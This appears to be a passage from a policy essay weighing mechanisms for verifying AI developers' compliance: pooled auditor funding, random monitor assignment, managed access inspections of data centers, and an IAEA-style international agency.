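**Paying auditors from a common pool** would fix an obvious weakness in the Illinois law. New York already collects a levy from large developers, which could pay for audits. A generous fee may have helped in Gujarat, but an AI developer can offer a good auditor a job that pays several times as much. The EU's check on the previous 12 months of contracts doesn't cover a job offer made the following year, so a pool scheme would need to ban auditors from moving straight to an audited company. That ban would discourage some of the few people who can do the work from becoming auditors.

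**Random assignment of monitors by an outside body** works best when there are many monitors. If only three firms can audit a leading AI model, a developer can build friendly relationships with all three, and random assignment no longer helps. Each firm would also learn the secrets of several competing developers. It makes more sense to inspect every large developer and choose at random what to inspect, because a company with a million training records can't prepare all of them for a check.

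**Managed access** lets a host cover what is secret, but in a data center the file an inspector needs to check is often itself secret. Covering the equipment would achieve little, because an inspector standing next to a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about what it is computing without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025). Software has to hide the secrets instead. Dual use makes this harder, since one cluster may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. Governments could make future inspections easier by keeping military work out of commercial data centers now.

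**An international agency** is a popular proposal, usually modeled on the IAEA. Large AI data centers are few and easy to find, so an agency could station inspectors at every one. But the IAEA measures uranium, and the amount needed for a bomb stays much the same, whereas the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its limits, and its members would argue over every change.

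The bigger difference is whom the agency would inspect. The US and China matter most in AI, but as recognised nuclear powers they don't have to accept the IAEA's full inspections. If an AI agency caught either of them cheating, it could report the case to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. It could still give each side an early warning if it monitored training runs in progress. Daley points out that a warning comes too late if inspectors detect a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied.
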